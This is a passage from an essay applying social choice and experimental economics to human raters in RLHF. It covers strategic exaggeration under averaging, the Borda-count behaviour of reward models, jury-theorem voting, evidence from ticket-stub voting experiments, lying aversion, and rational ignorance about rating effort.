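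x ≤ √(10m)

If the honest mean is 5, the strategic result is at most 7.07 and, by symmetry, at least 2.93. Renault and Trannoy (2011) report the same range on a scale from 0 to 1, where an average taste of 0.5 leads to an outcome within roughly 0.2 of 0.5. They note that the median could be anywhere on the scale for the same average taste.

The equilibrium assumes that raters know one another's preferences, which Renault and Trannoy concede is rarely true. Raters who don't know them still have a reason to exaggerate, because someone who wants a 6 and expects a mean near 4.5 should report 10. But 700 people who never see the running result are unlikely to settle on an average report of 8.57. If they all report 10, the mean is 7, which is higher than anyone wanted.

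Exaggeration can help some raters. In the example, the majority gets exactly what it wants and the minority ends up further away, so the average distance between the result and a rater's ideal falls from 2.1 points to 1.5. Whether a designer should mind depends on the purpose of the ratings. If the mean was supposed to estimate the quality of an answer, a 6 is misleading when raters produced it by reporting tens and zeros.

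### Why nobody can game a median

With an odd number of raters, the result could instead be the median, which is the middle report when all the reports are put in order. Suppose that each rater prefers results closer to their own ideal. If a rater's ideal is above the median, reporting a different number above the median doesn't change the result, and reporting a number below it either changes nothing or pulls the result down, away from the ideal. The same holds in reverse for a rater whose ideal is below the median, and a rater whose ideal is the median already has the best possible result. No rater can gain by misreporting, whether or not the other reports are honest, so the median is strategyproof.

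Economists call preferences of this kind single-peaked. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules are strategyproof for such preferences. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) restates the result, the strategyproof rules that are anonymous and never pick an outcome everyone would want to change in the same direction all take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, known as "phantom voters". Placing half the phantoms at each extreme gives the ordinary median, but no placement gives the mean.

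*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) cites a proof that spreading the phantoms evenly, the "uniform phantom mechanism", keeps the result closer to the mean in the worst case than any other placement. With ten raters, seven wanting a 6 and three wanting a 1, the phantoms sit at each whole number from 1 to 9, and the median of the 19 numbers is 6. The exaggerating raters also produced a 6 under the mean, because strategic averaging has the same outcome as this median when all raters count equally. A designer who adopts the rule gets honest reports, which are useful for other purposes, but doesn't get back the honest mean of 4.5.

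The ordinary median also gives 6 here, but the two rules often differ. If 51% of raters want a 6 and 49% want a 1, the honest mean is 3.55, the median with evenly spread phantoms is 5.1, and the ordinary median is 6. The ordinary median takes into account how many raters are in the smaller group, but not how extreme their opinion is.

The guarantee depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose the scale measures how fully a chatbot answers a risky question, and one rater thinks it should either answer completely (10) or refuse (0), and that a half-answer (5) is worst. If 500 others report 0 and 500 report 5, an honest 10 makes the median 5, while a false 0 makes it 0, which this rater prefers. With several scales, such as accuracy and tone, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers preferences that are separable, meaning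 roughly that what someone wants on one scale doesn't depend on the result on another. Proposals to train chatbots with medians have to make such assumptions.

### Three or more answers

Chatbot answers usually have no natural order from low to high, so raters can rank them in any way. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if people can hold any ranking, at least three options can win, and the rule picks a single winner without using chance, then only a dictatorship is strategyproof. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's favourite always wins. Having only two options does not guarantee strategyproofness, as Carson and colleagues point out, because some two-option rules, such as the perverse one, also reward lying.

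The theorem shows that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but not how often this happens or how much the person gains. The Borda count provides an example of such a lie. Under this voting rule, each rater ranks all the answers, and with four answers the top one gets 3 points, the next 2, then 1 and 0. Two raters rank the answers B, A, C, D. A third rater's honest ranking is A, B, C, D.

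| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two raters together | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Third rater, honest (A, B, C, D) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with an honest third rater | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Third rater, lying (A, C, D, B) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with a lying third rater | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The third rater makes A win by moving B from second place to last. The lie works because a Borda result depends on how far apart a rater places two options, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains. Here, C and D only widen the gap between A and B. Two of the three raters still prefer B to each of the other answers, so A wins even though it would lose a direct vote against B.

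In a large pool the trick pays only when A and B are nearly tied, and the rater has to know that they are the two contenders. Suppose instead that a rater has no idea which answers are in contention and thinks every pair equally likely to be close. The chance of tipping a given pair is then roughly proportional to the difference in points the rater gives the two answers. Adding up the gains over all pairs, the expected benefit is proportional to

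Σ (points given to an answer) × (value of that answer − average value of all the answers)

The rater maximises this sum by ranking the answers honestly, with the most points going to the best answer, the next most to the second best, and so on. So under a Borda count, a rater who knows nothing about the other raters has a small incentive to be honest. Learning which answers are the front-runners can give the rater a small incentive to lie instead.

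Unlike these rules, a well-designed vote between two options gives nobody a reason to change their answer when their beliefs about each option's support change. Carson and Groves point out that with three options, even a survey's wording can change a person's best choice by changing those beliefs.

### Reward models rank answers by a Borda count

RLHF asks raters for one comparison at a time, which avoids this problem for a single comparison taken alone. Let g be A's lead over B in the reward model, r(A) − r(B). Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means minimising the negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit, over all the recorded choices. For any scores, a choice of A adds exactly g less to the misfit than a choice of B would, so switching one choice from B to A subtracts g from the total and changes nothing else. The new best fit therefore gives A at least as large a lead as before, for any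 reward model, as long as the fitting finds the true minimum. A rater who cares only about A against B should choose the one they prefer, regardless of the dataset's size.

The problem arises from adding up comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda counts. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it beats another answer. When every rater has a full ranking, this is the usual points total on a different scale. In the table, B's 8 points out of a possible 9 mean that it would win eight ninths of its comparisons.

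Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let W(y) be the share of comparisons that answer y wins against a randomly drawn rival z. When the fit is as good as possible, every answer satisfies

W(y) = average over rivals z of 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))]

The right side is the win rate the model predicts. If it were below the actual rate for some answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. The right side also rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate always has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

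Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport, since this is a known weakness of the Borda count. The third rater in the table would misreport by choosing C over B and D over B whenever those pairs came up. By the rater's own standards, each lie makes the reward model worse on the question at hand, but it also lowers B's overall score, which helps A. The incentive arises because the wins are pooled into one score per answer, so that each vote influences a second outcome, in the terms of Carson and colleagues. Repetition alone need not create such an incentive, since *Truth in Consequentiality* derives general conditions under which a series of binary choices remains incentive compatible.

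How much a developer should worry about dishonest rating depends partly on what the raters know. A hired rater usually sees two unfamiliar answers and doesn't know which others are in the running, and for such a rater the calculation above favours honesty. An organised group that wants to suppress a recognisable kind of answer, such as refusals, knows much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive to rate dishonestly exists, but they don't measure how large it is or whether anyone acts on it.

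The Borda reading also describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. *Aggregation* warns that oversampling some kinds of response, such as long ones, changes the implicit voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe two other departures from the ideal. First, many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the model, which then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). In our table, B wins all three of its contests even after the lie, so the lie fails, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that other lies succeed under this rule in other situations. Second, a real reward model scores all answers with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose scores are linear in fixed features can rank one answer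 above another even when every rater prefers the second.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them. Those few have a strong reason to want more weight than the count gives them.

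### Overstating a preference by being too consistent

Repeated comparisons do let a rater gain more weight. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are inconsistent, especially, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes, when they see little difference between two options. Someone who scores A 0.5 higher than B should choose A about 62% of the time, and someone who scores it 2 higher should do so about 88% of the time. More consistent choices therefore produce a larger gap between the fitted scores, so a rater with a mild preference can make it look strong by choosing the same option every time.

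Suppose half of a pool mildly prefers concise answers, with a gap of 0.5, and the other half strongly prefers detailed ones, with a gap of 2. If everyone answers as the model assumes, concise answers win 37% of comparisons and the fitted score gap is 0.53 in favour of detail. If the first group instead always chooses the concise answer, concise answers win 56% and the fitted gap is 0.24 in their favour. If the second group also always chooses the detailed answer, the comparisons split evenly. The data then no longer show how strongly each group feels, as happened when raters replaced their scores with tens and zeros.

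It is debatable whether this counts as lying. Every choice of the concise answer agrees with the rater's underlying preference, and in a simple majority vote it would be the honest choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines misreporting as answering with the probabilities that belong to a different set of preferences. The paper avoids defining it through individual answers because that would blur the line between manipulating the data and correcting noise afterward. By this definition, a rater who always chooses the concise answer is misreporting.

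*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the score gap by a number θ that represents an annotator's commitment. At θ = 0 the annotator answers at random, and at θ = 1 the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The formula also allows θ to exceed 1. An annotator with θ = 4 responds to a gap of 0.5 as an honest annotator would respond to a gap of 2. A company that values consistent raters could therefore favour people who exaggerate or apply a crude rule, such as always picking the shorter answer.

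### Raters who want the same result but have different evidence

So far the raters have wanted different things, but in many tasks they judge something they would all agree on if they knew enough, such as whether a medical answer contains an error. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if each person is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. The theorem assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voting this way may not be an equilibrium, even when everyone has the same goal.

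Suppose half of all answers contain an error. Each rater notices an error in 40% of the answers that have one, and mistakenly sees one in 10% of the answers that don't. A rater who sees an error should put the chance that there is one at 80%, and a rater who sees none should put it at 40%. Sincere raters therefore vote for what they saw. But with 1,001 of them and a majority rule, a flawed answer gets only about 400 votes against, and nearly every flawed answer passes.

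A rater who noticed nothing can change the result only if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 raters voted "error". About 400 would normally do so if there were an error and about 100 if there were none, so a count of 500 is unlikely in both cases but far less likely without an error. Each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds of an error by (0.4 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.67, and a tie contains 500 such pairs. So when the rater's vote matters, there is almost certainly an error, and the rater should vote "error" despite having noticed none.

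If everyone reasoned like this and ignored their own evidence, the vote would be useless. In a better equilibrium, roughly a third of the raters who notice nothing vote "error" anyway. Then about 60% vote "error" when there is one and 40% when there isn't, and the majority is almost always right. A tie is now nearly as likely in either case, so assuming a tie no longer gives a rater reason to ignore what they saw.

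Andrew McLennan explained in 1998 why some good equilibrium must exist. When all raters share one payoff, the strategies that make it as high as possible form an equilibrium, because if one rater could gain by deviating, everyone would gain, and the payoff wouldn't have been the highest possible. So whenever sincere voting works well in a large pool, some equilibrium works at least as well, though the argument doesn't show how raters could find it.

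Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1997) let voters differ in their preferences as well as their evidence, as raters would if some tolerated small errors more than others. They found that as the electorate grows, the fraction of voters whose vote depends on their own evidence falls towards zero, but the outcome is still almost certainly the one the voters would have chosen if all the evidence had been public. This second result generally fails if voters are also uncertain about how preferences are distributed across the electorate, as raters judging unfamiliar material probably are.

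The incentive to vote strategically is also very weak. If raters in the example vote sincerely, the chance that exactly 500 of the other 1,000 notice a real error, so that one rater's vote decides the result, is about 3 in 100 billion. A rater with a million dollars at stake would gain about a thousandth of a cent by voting strategically. Most people will report what they saw, so changing the rule makes more sense than hoping for strategic raters. In the example, the evidence favours an error once 227 of the 1,001 raters report one. If the company sets the threshold at 227, voting for what one saw is an equilibrium, and the pool almost always gets the right answer.

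The reasoning about ties applies only when a threshold decides the outcome. *Voting as communicating* analyses elections in which the winner treats the margin of victory as information about the best policy. Voters then try to shape the winner's beliefs instead of helping a candidate win, and every vote moves the policy a little. RLHF resembles this case because reward scores respond to margins. If the scores in our example came from the log odds of an "error" vote, sincere raters would separate flawed answers from sound ones by 1.79 points. Raters who followed the strategy that improved the majority vote would cut that gap to 0.81.

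## Do people answer truthfully when their answer hardly counts?

In a vote between two options, honesty is the best choice as long as the vote has any influence, so theory predicts that people will vote the same way whether their vote counts for a lot or very little. Economists have tested this mainly with votes on buying something for a whole group. They wanted to know whether to trust surveys about what people would pay for public goods, such as cleaner rivers, since respondents rarely know how much the survey will affect policy.

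### A vote on baseball tickets

In April 2001, Carson and colleagues recruited visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, and paid them $10 each. In a room next to the show, they voted on whether everyone present should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the 1996 game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone had to pay and got a stub. Otherwise, nobody did.

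In three other groups, if a majority voted yes, a ten-sided die decided whether the vote was binding. Another group voted hypothetically, knowing that nothing would happen. The researchers also gave two groups a reason to misreport. If a majority in these groups voted yes, the voters would get the stubs for certain, and the die would decide only whether they had to pay.

| What a yes majority led to | Voters | Share voting yes |
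|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| An 80% chance that everyone pays and gets a stub | 46 | 41.3% |
| A 50% chance of the same | 52 | 48.1% |
| A 20% chance of the same | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing (hypothetical vote) | 58 | 60.3% |
| A stub for certain, with an 80% chance of paying | 55 | 58.2% |
| A stub for certain, with a 20% chance of paying | 49 | 71.4% |

In the first four groups, the share voting yes shows no trend as the chance of a binding vote falls. Across those groups, 45% voted yes, compared with 60% in the hypothetical group, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. After accounting for age, income and whether the voter was a dealer, the researchers also found that the hypothetical votes were noisier. They found no sign that votes in the first four groups grew noisier as the chance of a binding vote fell.

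The last two groups show that people do respond to a reason to misreport. Someone who thinks a stub is worth $5 should vote no whenever a yes majority can provide a stub only at the full $10 price. If a yes majority guarantees the stub but carries only a 20% chance of having to pay, the expected price is $2, so the same person should vote yes. At an 80% chance, the expected price is $8, so fewer people have a reason to vote yes. The yes shares follow this pattern, though the difference between 58% and 71% could be due to chance. Carson and colleagues call this misreporting because the vote overstates how many people would pay $10 for a stub, although the voters were responding sensibly to the offer.

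The groups were small, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the size of the influence matters. Given the reported standard error, the true difference between the 20% and 100% groups could be about 16 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between real and hypothetical votes. The result fits the theory well, but it would also fit a moderate effect in either direction.

Each voter also had very little money at stake, even when the vote was certain to bind. Suppose a voter is one of 50 people in the room, and each of the others votes yes with a probability of 45%. One vote then decides the result about 8% of the time, or 1.6% if the result has only a 20% chance of binding. A person who values the stub at $5 but votes yes anyway loses an average of 40 cents in the first case and 8 cents in the second. People probably didn't work out either amount. They may simply have treated the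 vote as a real decision only if it could cost them $10.

Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, compare these results with a similar experiment by Craig Landry and John List, one of Carson's co-authors, that used American football ticket stubs. At a price of $5, 33% voted yes when the vote was binding, 32% when a coin flip decided whether it was binding, and 84% when it was hypothetical. At $10, the shares were 19%, 20% and 75%. The coin flip again made no visible difference, but people exaggerated much more in the hypothetical vote than they did in the baseball experiment.

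### Are the binding votes truthful?

Both sports-card experiments compare one group's votes with another's. They use the binding vote as the benchmark for truthful answers because, in theory, it should be truthful, but nobody knows what a stub was worth to each visitor.

Laboratory experiments can test whether people vote truthfully by setting how much each participant gains if a proposal passes. In one design that Poe and Vossler describe, each participant learns how much money they will receive if the proposal passes. If it passes, everyone also pays $5, so a participant should vote yes if they would receive $7 and no if they would receive $3. Across four studies of this general kind, 556 of 603 votes (92.2%) matched the voter's financial interest.

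In most of the studies, the votes that went against the voter's own interest were concentrated among people with less than about 50 cents to gain or lose from the result. Poe and Vossler suggest that these voters may not have cared enough about such small sums, or that some of them cared about what the others would earn. One group of students in Northern Ireland often voted against their own interest even with $2 at stake, and Poe and Vossler don't explain this exception. Apart from that group, binding votes seem to reflect people's true preferences well, though they are least reliable for people who hardly care which option wins.

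Participants in these experiments are told the exact chance that their answers will affect the result, whereas people who run real surveys usually promise only to pass the results on to somebody. Poe and Vossler report an experiment by Christian Vossler and Mary Evans that imitates this vagueness. Students voted on whether everyone in their group should pay for a recycling container in a classroom. In one version, the experimenters told the students that the votes were only advice, but that more yes votes would make approval more likely. The answers did not differ detectably from those in a binding vote. In a hypothetical version, the students appeared willing to pay roughly twice as much.

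In a rare test outside the laboratory, Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about a public water supply before the village held a referendum on it. At a cost of $250 a quarter, 48.4% of survey respondents were in favour, compared with 45.7% of voters in the referendum. Respondents had clear reason to think the survey mattered, because the village had commissioned it to help decide whether to hold a vote.

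### Evidence that a small chance is not enough

Earlier experiments suggest otherwise. In *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?*, Cummings and Taylor (1998) asked groups recruited in Atlanta whether to fund booklets about an environmental hazard for poor people in New Mexico, and varied the probability that the answers would have real consequences. They concluded that the link between a survey and an actual payment must be "rather powerful" before people accurately report what they would pay.

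*Truth in Consequentiality* reports an intermediate result from an experiment with 220 people in Quebec City. Each participant voted on twelve proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. Three of the four groups could end up paying for a real planting. The fourth paid nothing directly, but the researchers told all four groups that they would share the results with policymakers.

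In one of the paying groups, the researchers drew one of the twelve proposals at random and carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. With about 29 people in a session, each vote changed the chance of a given planting by about 0.3 percentage points. That is close to the influence of a rater in a pool of 1,700 who has little idea how the others will choose. Another paying group didn't learn the rule in advance. Its votes implied statistically the same values, though with more noise. A quarter of that group said they had considered how others might vote, but most of those who had thought it affected only one or two of their answers.

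The fourth group's answers implied a willingness to pay about C$60 for a typical planting, compared with C$46.10 in the first paying group. The researchers then asked everyone how far they thought the authorities would take their answers into account. Leaving out the six people in the fourth group who said "not at all" or "very weakly" barely changed the estimate. When the researchers also left out those who said "weakly", it fell to C$54.50 and was no longer statistically different from the paying group's. The researchers conclude that people must see "higher than merely an epsilon chance" of consequences.

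I would put less weight on this threshold than on the overall gap. Removing everyone who saw at most a weak influence left only 30 of the 55 people, and their estimate was still 18% higher than the paying group's. A difference of that size is harder to distinguish from chance in a smaller sample, though the individual estimates also moved towards the paying groups' values. People also chose their own answer to the question about influence, so those who said "moderately" may have differed from the rest in other ways.

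In a mail survey reported in *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation* (2015), Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues asked residents of two North Carolina counties whether they would support a one-time tax of between $5 and $150 for water conservation. They also asked residents to rate how likely county policymakers were to take the survey into account, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They received 591 replies.

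| Belief that policymakers will listen | Would vote for the tax |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 46% |

Here, the people who saw no influence were the least supportive, whereas the hypothetical voters in Tucson were more supportive than the others. Groothuis and colleagues interpret many of the refusals as protests. Among people who answered 1 or 2, support showed no clear relation to the size of the tax, and their estimated willingness to pay was zero. Among the rest, support fell as the tax rose, as expected if they were considering the price. But someone who distrusts the county government may both oppose its taxes and expect it to ignore surveys, in which case the doubt about influence doesn't cause the no vote. A higher proposed tax also made people less likely to believe the survey would count.

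Other surveys have produced mixed results. In a survey about Iowa lakes that Poe and Vossler describe, people who saw at least a minimal chance of affecting policy gave similar answers, and only those who saw no chance answered differently. According to Groothuis and colleagues, Matthew Interis and Daniel Petrolia found no such difference in questions with two options but did find one in questions with more options.

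### Why the experiments might disagree

Carson and colleagues suggest that the participants in Atlanta thought they were influencing something besides the vote. If the group declined to pay for the booklets, another group might pay, or somebody might start a fundraising drive. A yes vote could seem to encourage these efforts without the voter having to pay. The situation would then resemble the free-stub treatments, where the share of yes votes also rose as the chance of having to pay fell. This explanation fits the pattern, but it depends on a guess about what the participants believed.

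People may also enjoy supporting a good cause, and if that pleasure is fixed, it matters more as their influence falls. Suppose people get 10 cents' worth of pleasure from voting yes, and the price is $10. If a vote has an 8% chance of deciding the result, the pleasure makes up for an expected loss of 10 cents, so anyone who values the good at more than $8.75 will vote yes. At 1.6%, anyone who values it at more than $3.75 will. The share voting yes should then rise as the chance of a binding vote falls. Booklets for poor families offer more of this pleasure than baseball souvenirs do, which could explain why the probability mattered in Atlanta and made no visible difference in Tucson. Neither experiment separates this explanation from Carson's.

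The studies also measure influence differently. The visitors in Tucson saw a die and knew the odds. The people in Quebec heard that the researchers would inform policymakers, and those who described their influence as "weak" may have meant that they had none. A threshold in how people describe their influence therefore needn't be a threshold in the probability that their answer counts.

Finally, people may answer hypothetical questions honestly but inaccurately, because they don't know what they would do until they have to do it. *Do people always pay less than they say?* describes auction experiments in which researchers told some bidders what an item was worth to them, while others had to decide for themselves what a real item was worth. Hypothetical and real bids agreed when bidders were told the value, but hypothetical bids were higher than the real ones when bidders had to decide it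 themselves. If people lied whenever lying had no consequences for them, both groups should have given unreliable hypothetical bids.

A rater who checks an answer against a detailed rubric is like the bidder with an assigned value, while a rater who has to say which of two poems they prefer must work out a value of their own. If the auction result also holds for rating, having negligible influence should harm rubric-based ratings less than preference ratings.

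### When a dislike of lying outweighs the gain

Many people would rather tell the truth even if a lie would go undetected. If lying feels as bad as losing an amount c, and no rater can gain more than G/n by lying in a pool of n, honesty is strictly better once

n > G/c

Suppose someone would pay $100 to move an average rating from one end of the scale to the other, and one cent to avoid lying. With more than 10,000 raters ($100/$0.01), this person does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report, even though averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate.

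The formula applies only when the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for an average. The gain shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(2/(πn)), if a rule that rewards lying picks a single winner and a rater knows that opinion is evenly split. The pool of raters then has to be far larger.

| Cost of lying | Pool size if the gain is $100/n | Pool size if the gain is $100 × √(2/(πn)) |
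|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 10,000 | about 64 million |
| $0.10 | 1,000 | about 640,000 |
| $1.00 | 100 | about 6,400 |

Economists have studied small preferences for honesty in implementation theory, which looks for rules under which every equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants. A rule with a good equilibrium often has bad ones too, such as one where 1,001 raters all choose A even though they all prefer B. Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 2008 that even a slight dislike of lying, combined with small fines, can remove the bad equilibria.

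Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (2012) rely on an even weaker motive. They call a person partially honest if that person prefers the truth whenever a lie wouldn't bring a better result. If there are at least three people and one of them is partially honest, the designer can achieve any goal that satisfies "no veto power", even without knowing who the partially honest person is. "No veto power" roughly means that one person can't block an option that everyone else ranks first.

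Partial honesty in this sense is of limited use in a rating pool. Dutta and Sen assume that participants know one another's preferences, and the designer can build an elaborate rule around that knowledge. A partially honest rater also lies for any gain, however small, so this rater tells the truth with exactly zero influence but exaggerates with an influence of one in a million if the rule rewards it. Getting honest ratings from large pools requires raters whose reluctance to lie is stronger than the pull of a tiny gain.

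### How much money do people give up to stay honest?

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher number. Nobody can check an individual report, but the researchers know what the average would be if everyone told the truth. Across the experiments, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying.

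Suppose participants earn a dollar for each point they report rolling on the die. Honest participants earn $3.50 on average, and a group in which everyone claims a six earns $6 each. A group that gives up three quarters of the $2.50 difference earns about $4.13 on average. That average could arise if a quarter of the group always claimed a six and the rest told the truth, or if many people exaggerated a little.

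These participants could keep all the money from a lie, whatever the others did, while a rater in a large pool usually stands to gain a fraction of a cent by changing the result. Even so small a gain may not eliminate lying, because Abeler and his co-authors found in the same data that the size of the payment made little difference to how much people lied. If everyone weighed the gain against a fixed reluctance to lie, raising the payment should produce many more lies. Some people lie for small sums, and others stay honest when the sums are larger.

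A minority of liars can still distort an average. Suppose 1,000 raters all think an answer deserves a 7, but a quarter of them report 10 because they expect the others to be too harsh. If the rest answer honestly, the average becomes 7.75.

A rating is also easier to exaggerate than a die roll, because someone who gives a decent answer full marks can tell themselves it was excellent, while a participant who rolls a two and reports a six knows the report is false. Abeler and his co-authors concluded that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest. The second motive may be weak when nobody could call a single rating false. A dislike of lying also doesn't make raters read carefully, so lack of effort needs its own remedies.

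### When a good impression costs nothing

If people will give up money to feel honest, raters may also give up their influence on the result by scoring more generously than they think is deserved, because it feels generous. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that voters in large elections often use their vote to express an attitude, as a fan does by cheering for a team, because one vote is so unlikely to change the result.

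Suppose a rater would pay ten dollars for the chatbot they use to answer bluntly. Choosing the gentler of two answers feels kinder, and that feeling is worth five cents to them. With 100 other raters whose leanings are unknown, a vote for bluntness is worth about 47 cents through its effect on the result, so the rater chooses the blunt answer. With 1,000 others, the vote is worth about five cents, and the two motives balance. With 10,000 others, it is worth half a cent, and the rater chooses the gentle answer. If everyone is in the same position, the pool will produce a gentle chatbot even though every rater would prefer a blunt one.

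Raters who dislike lying would not do this if avoiding the lie was worth more than five cents to them. In a very large pool, their choice therefore depends on which of the two feelings is stronger.

Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) tested whether people become more generous as their votes matter less. His participants voted on whether everyone should give money to charity, and he varied the share of yes votes needed for the proposal to pass, which changes how likely one vote is to decide the result. The theory predicts more yes votes when that is unlikely, but he did not find this pattern. People tended to vote yes when they expected others to.

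Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) argue instead that large elections favour whichever option voters regard as more ethical, for two reasons. As the chance of being decisive falls, a voter gives up less by choosing the ethical option over the selfish one. If voting is voluntary and has a cost, the people who still vote are also increasingly those who care most about doing the right thing. Voting in their laboratory elections was consistent with this moral bias.

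Differences in how people expected others to vote could explain some of the disagreement. In Tyran's experiment, a person's chance of being decisive depended partly on how many others voted yes, and generous people often expect others to be generous. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having little influence from the effect of following the crowd. Following the crowd is also a concern in itself, because a rater who follows the presumed majority adds no information, and this can happen at any level of influence.

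Whether a moral vote is dishonest depends on what the rater was asked. If a rater who prefers blunt answers is asked which answer they would rather receive, choosing the gentle one is a false report, but the same choice may be sincere if the question is which answer is better for users in general. A developer who wants judgements about the public good might welcome the moral bias, as long as raters aren't merely choosing what looks virtuous.

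### From ticket stubs to chatbot answers

A visitor to the sports-card show who voted yes might have had to pay $10 and would have received something in return. A hired rater who never uses the chatbot has nothing comparable to gain or lose from the result. That rater may be most like a participant in the hypothetical vote, even if the developer uses every rating. If so, telling raters that their work matters would have little effect unless they care about the chatbot's users.

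People who overstate what they would pay in a hypothetical vote are ignoring a price. Choosing between two chatbot answers involves no price, so the direction of that error doesn't carry over. If raters with no stake in the result do drift, it may be towards the answer that seems more polite or cautious, or the one they think others will choose. The voting experiments make this plausible but don't measure it.

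The experiments also asked for few decisions. The visitors in Tucson voted once, and the participants in Quebec voted twelve times, after a presentation with photographs. A rater who compares hundreds of pairs may stop thinking about consequences after the first few, so a result from a single vote may not hold for a full day of rating.

A developer could test this directly by copying the Tucson design. The developer would randomly assign raters to groups and tell each group the probability that their choices would go into the training data, such as 100%, 20% or 0%. In some pairs, one answer should be more useful to the rater and the other should make a better impression. The groups would need to be much larger than those in Tucson. A study needs about 1,600 independent choices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% in one group and 55% in another. It needs more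 if each rater makes many choices, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

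## Why would a rater take part and take care?

In a large pool, even a slight dislike of lying can keep a rater honest, but the rater still has to read carefully enough to form a useful opinion. As the pool grows, the rater gains less from careful reading, though it takes just as much time.

### What three careful minutes are worth

Say a rater can skim both answers and pick the better one 60% of the time, or spend three more minutes and pick it 80% of the time. To someone who cares only about the result, those three minutes are worth

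chance of being decisive × stake × gain in accuracy

If ten dollars is at stake in a pool of 1,001 raters and opinion is evenly split, that is 0.025 × $10 × 0.2, or about 5 cents. If the others lean 55 to 45, it is 0.00017 × $10 × 0.2, or about a thirtieth of a cent.

For comparison, US raters who worked on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, which cites the Guardian. At $16 an hour, a rater earns 80 cents in three minutes.

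| Other raters | Value of care, others split evenly | Others lean 55 to 45 | Lean unknown, anywhere from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 cents | 10 cents | 9 cents |
| 1,000 | 5 cents | 0.03 cents | 1 cent |
| 10,000 | 1.6 cents | practically nothing | 0.1 cents |

On these figures, care doesn't pay even in a pool of five. The four other raters tie at most 37.5% of the time, so care is worth at most 75 cents, which is less than it costs. Care pays only in a pool of three, where it is worth up to a dollar. For care to pay in the pool of 1,001, the rater would need about $160 at stake if opinion is evenly split, $800 if the lean is unknown, and $24,000 if the others lean 55 to 45.

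The wage is a rough measure, because a rater paid by the hour earns the same for skimming as for reading and saves only effort. The altruistic rater described earlier had $10,000 at stake through the chatbot's users. For that rater, care is worth about $50 in the even pool but only 33 cents in the lopsided one, so even an altruistic rater might skim the lopsided comparisons. *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) uses a model of ethical voters because the usual models of elections don't explain why anyone takes the trouble to become informed.

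### Rational ignorance

Anthony Downs made this argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A voter benefits from a well-informed electorate even without learning anything, and can't fix a badly informed one by studying alone, so the voter does better to save the effort. Economists call this choice rational ignorance. Since all voters are in this position, Downs concluded that the election doesn't reflect what they really want.

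In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003, final version 2006), Martinelli separates the weak claim that each voter learns very little from the strong claim that the result is therefore no better than a coin toss. His model supports the weak claim and contradicts the strong one, at least under some conditions.

In the simplest version, all the raters want the better of two answers to win, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. A rater chooses how much accuracy to buy. With accuracy x, the rater votes for the better answer with probability 1/2 + x, so x = 0 is a coin toss and x = 0.3 means being right 80% of the time. This costs c(x), and each further bit of accuracy costs more than the last. Raters keep buying until the next bit costs as much as it is worth to them:

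c′(x) = stake × C(2n, n) × (1/4 − x²)ⁿ

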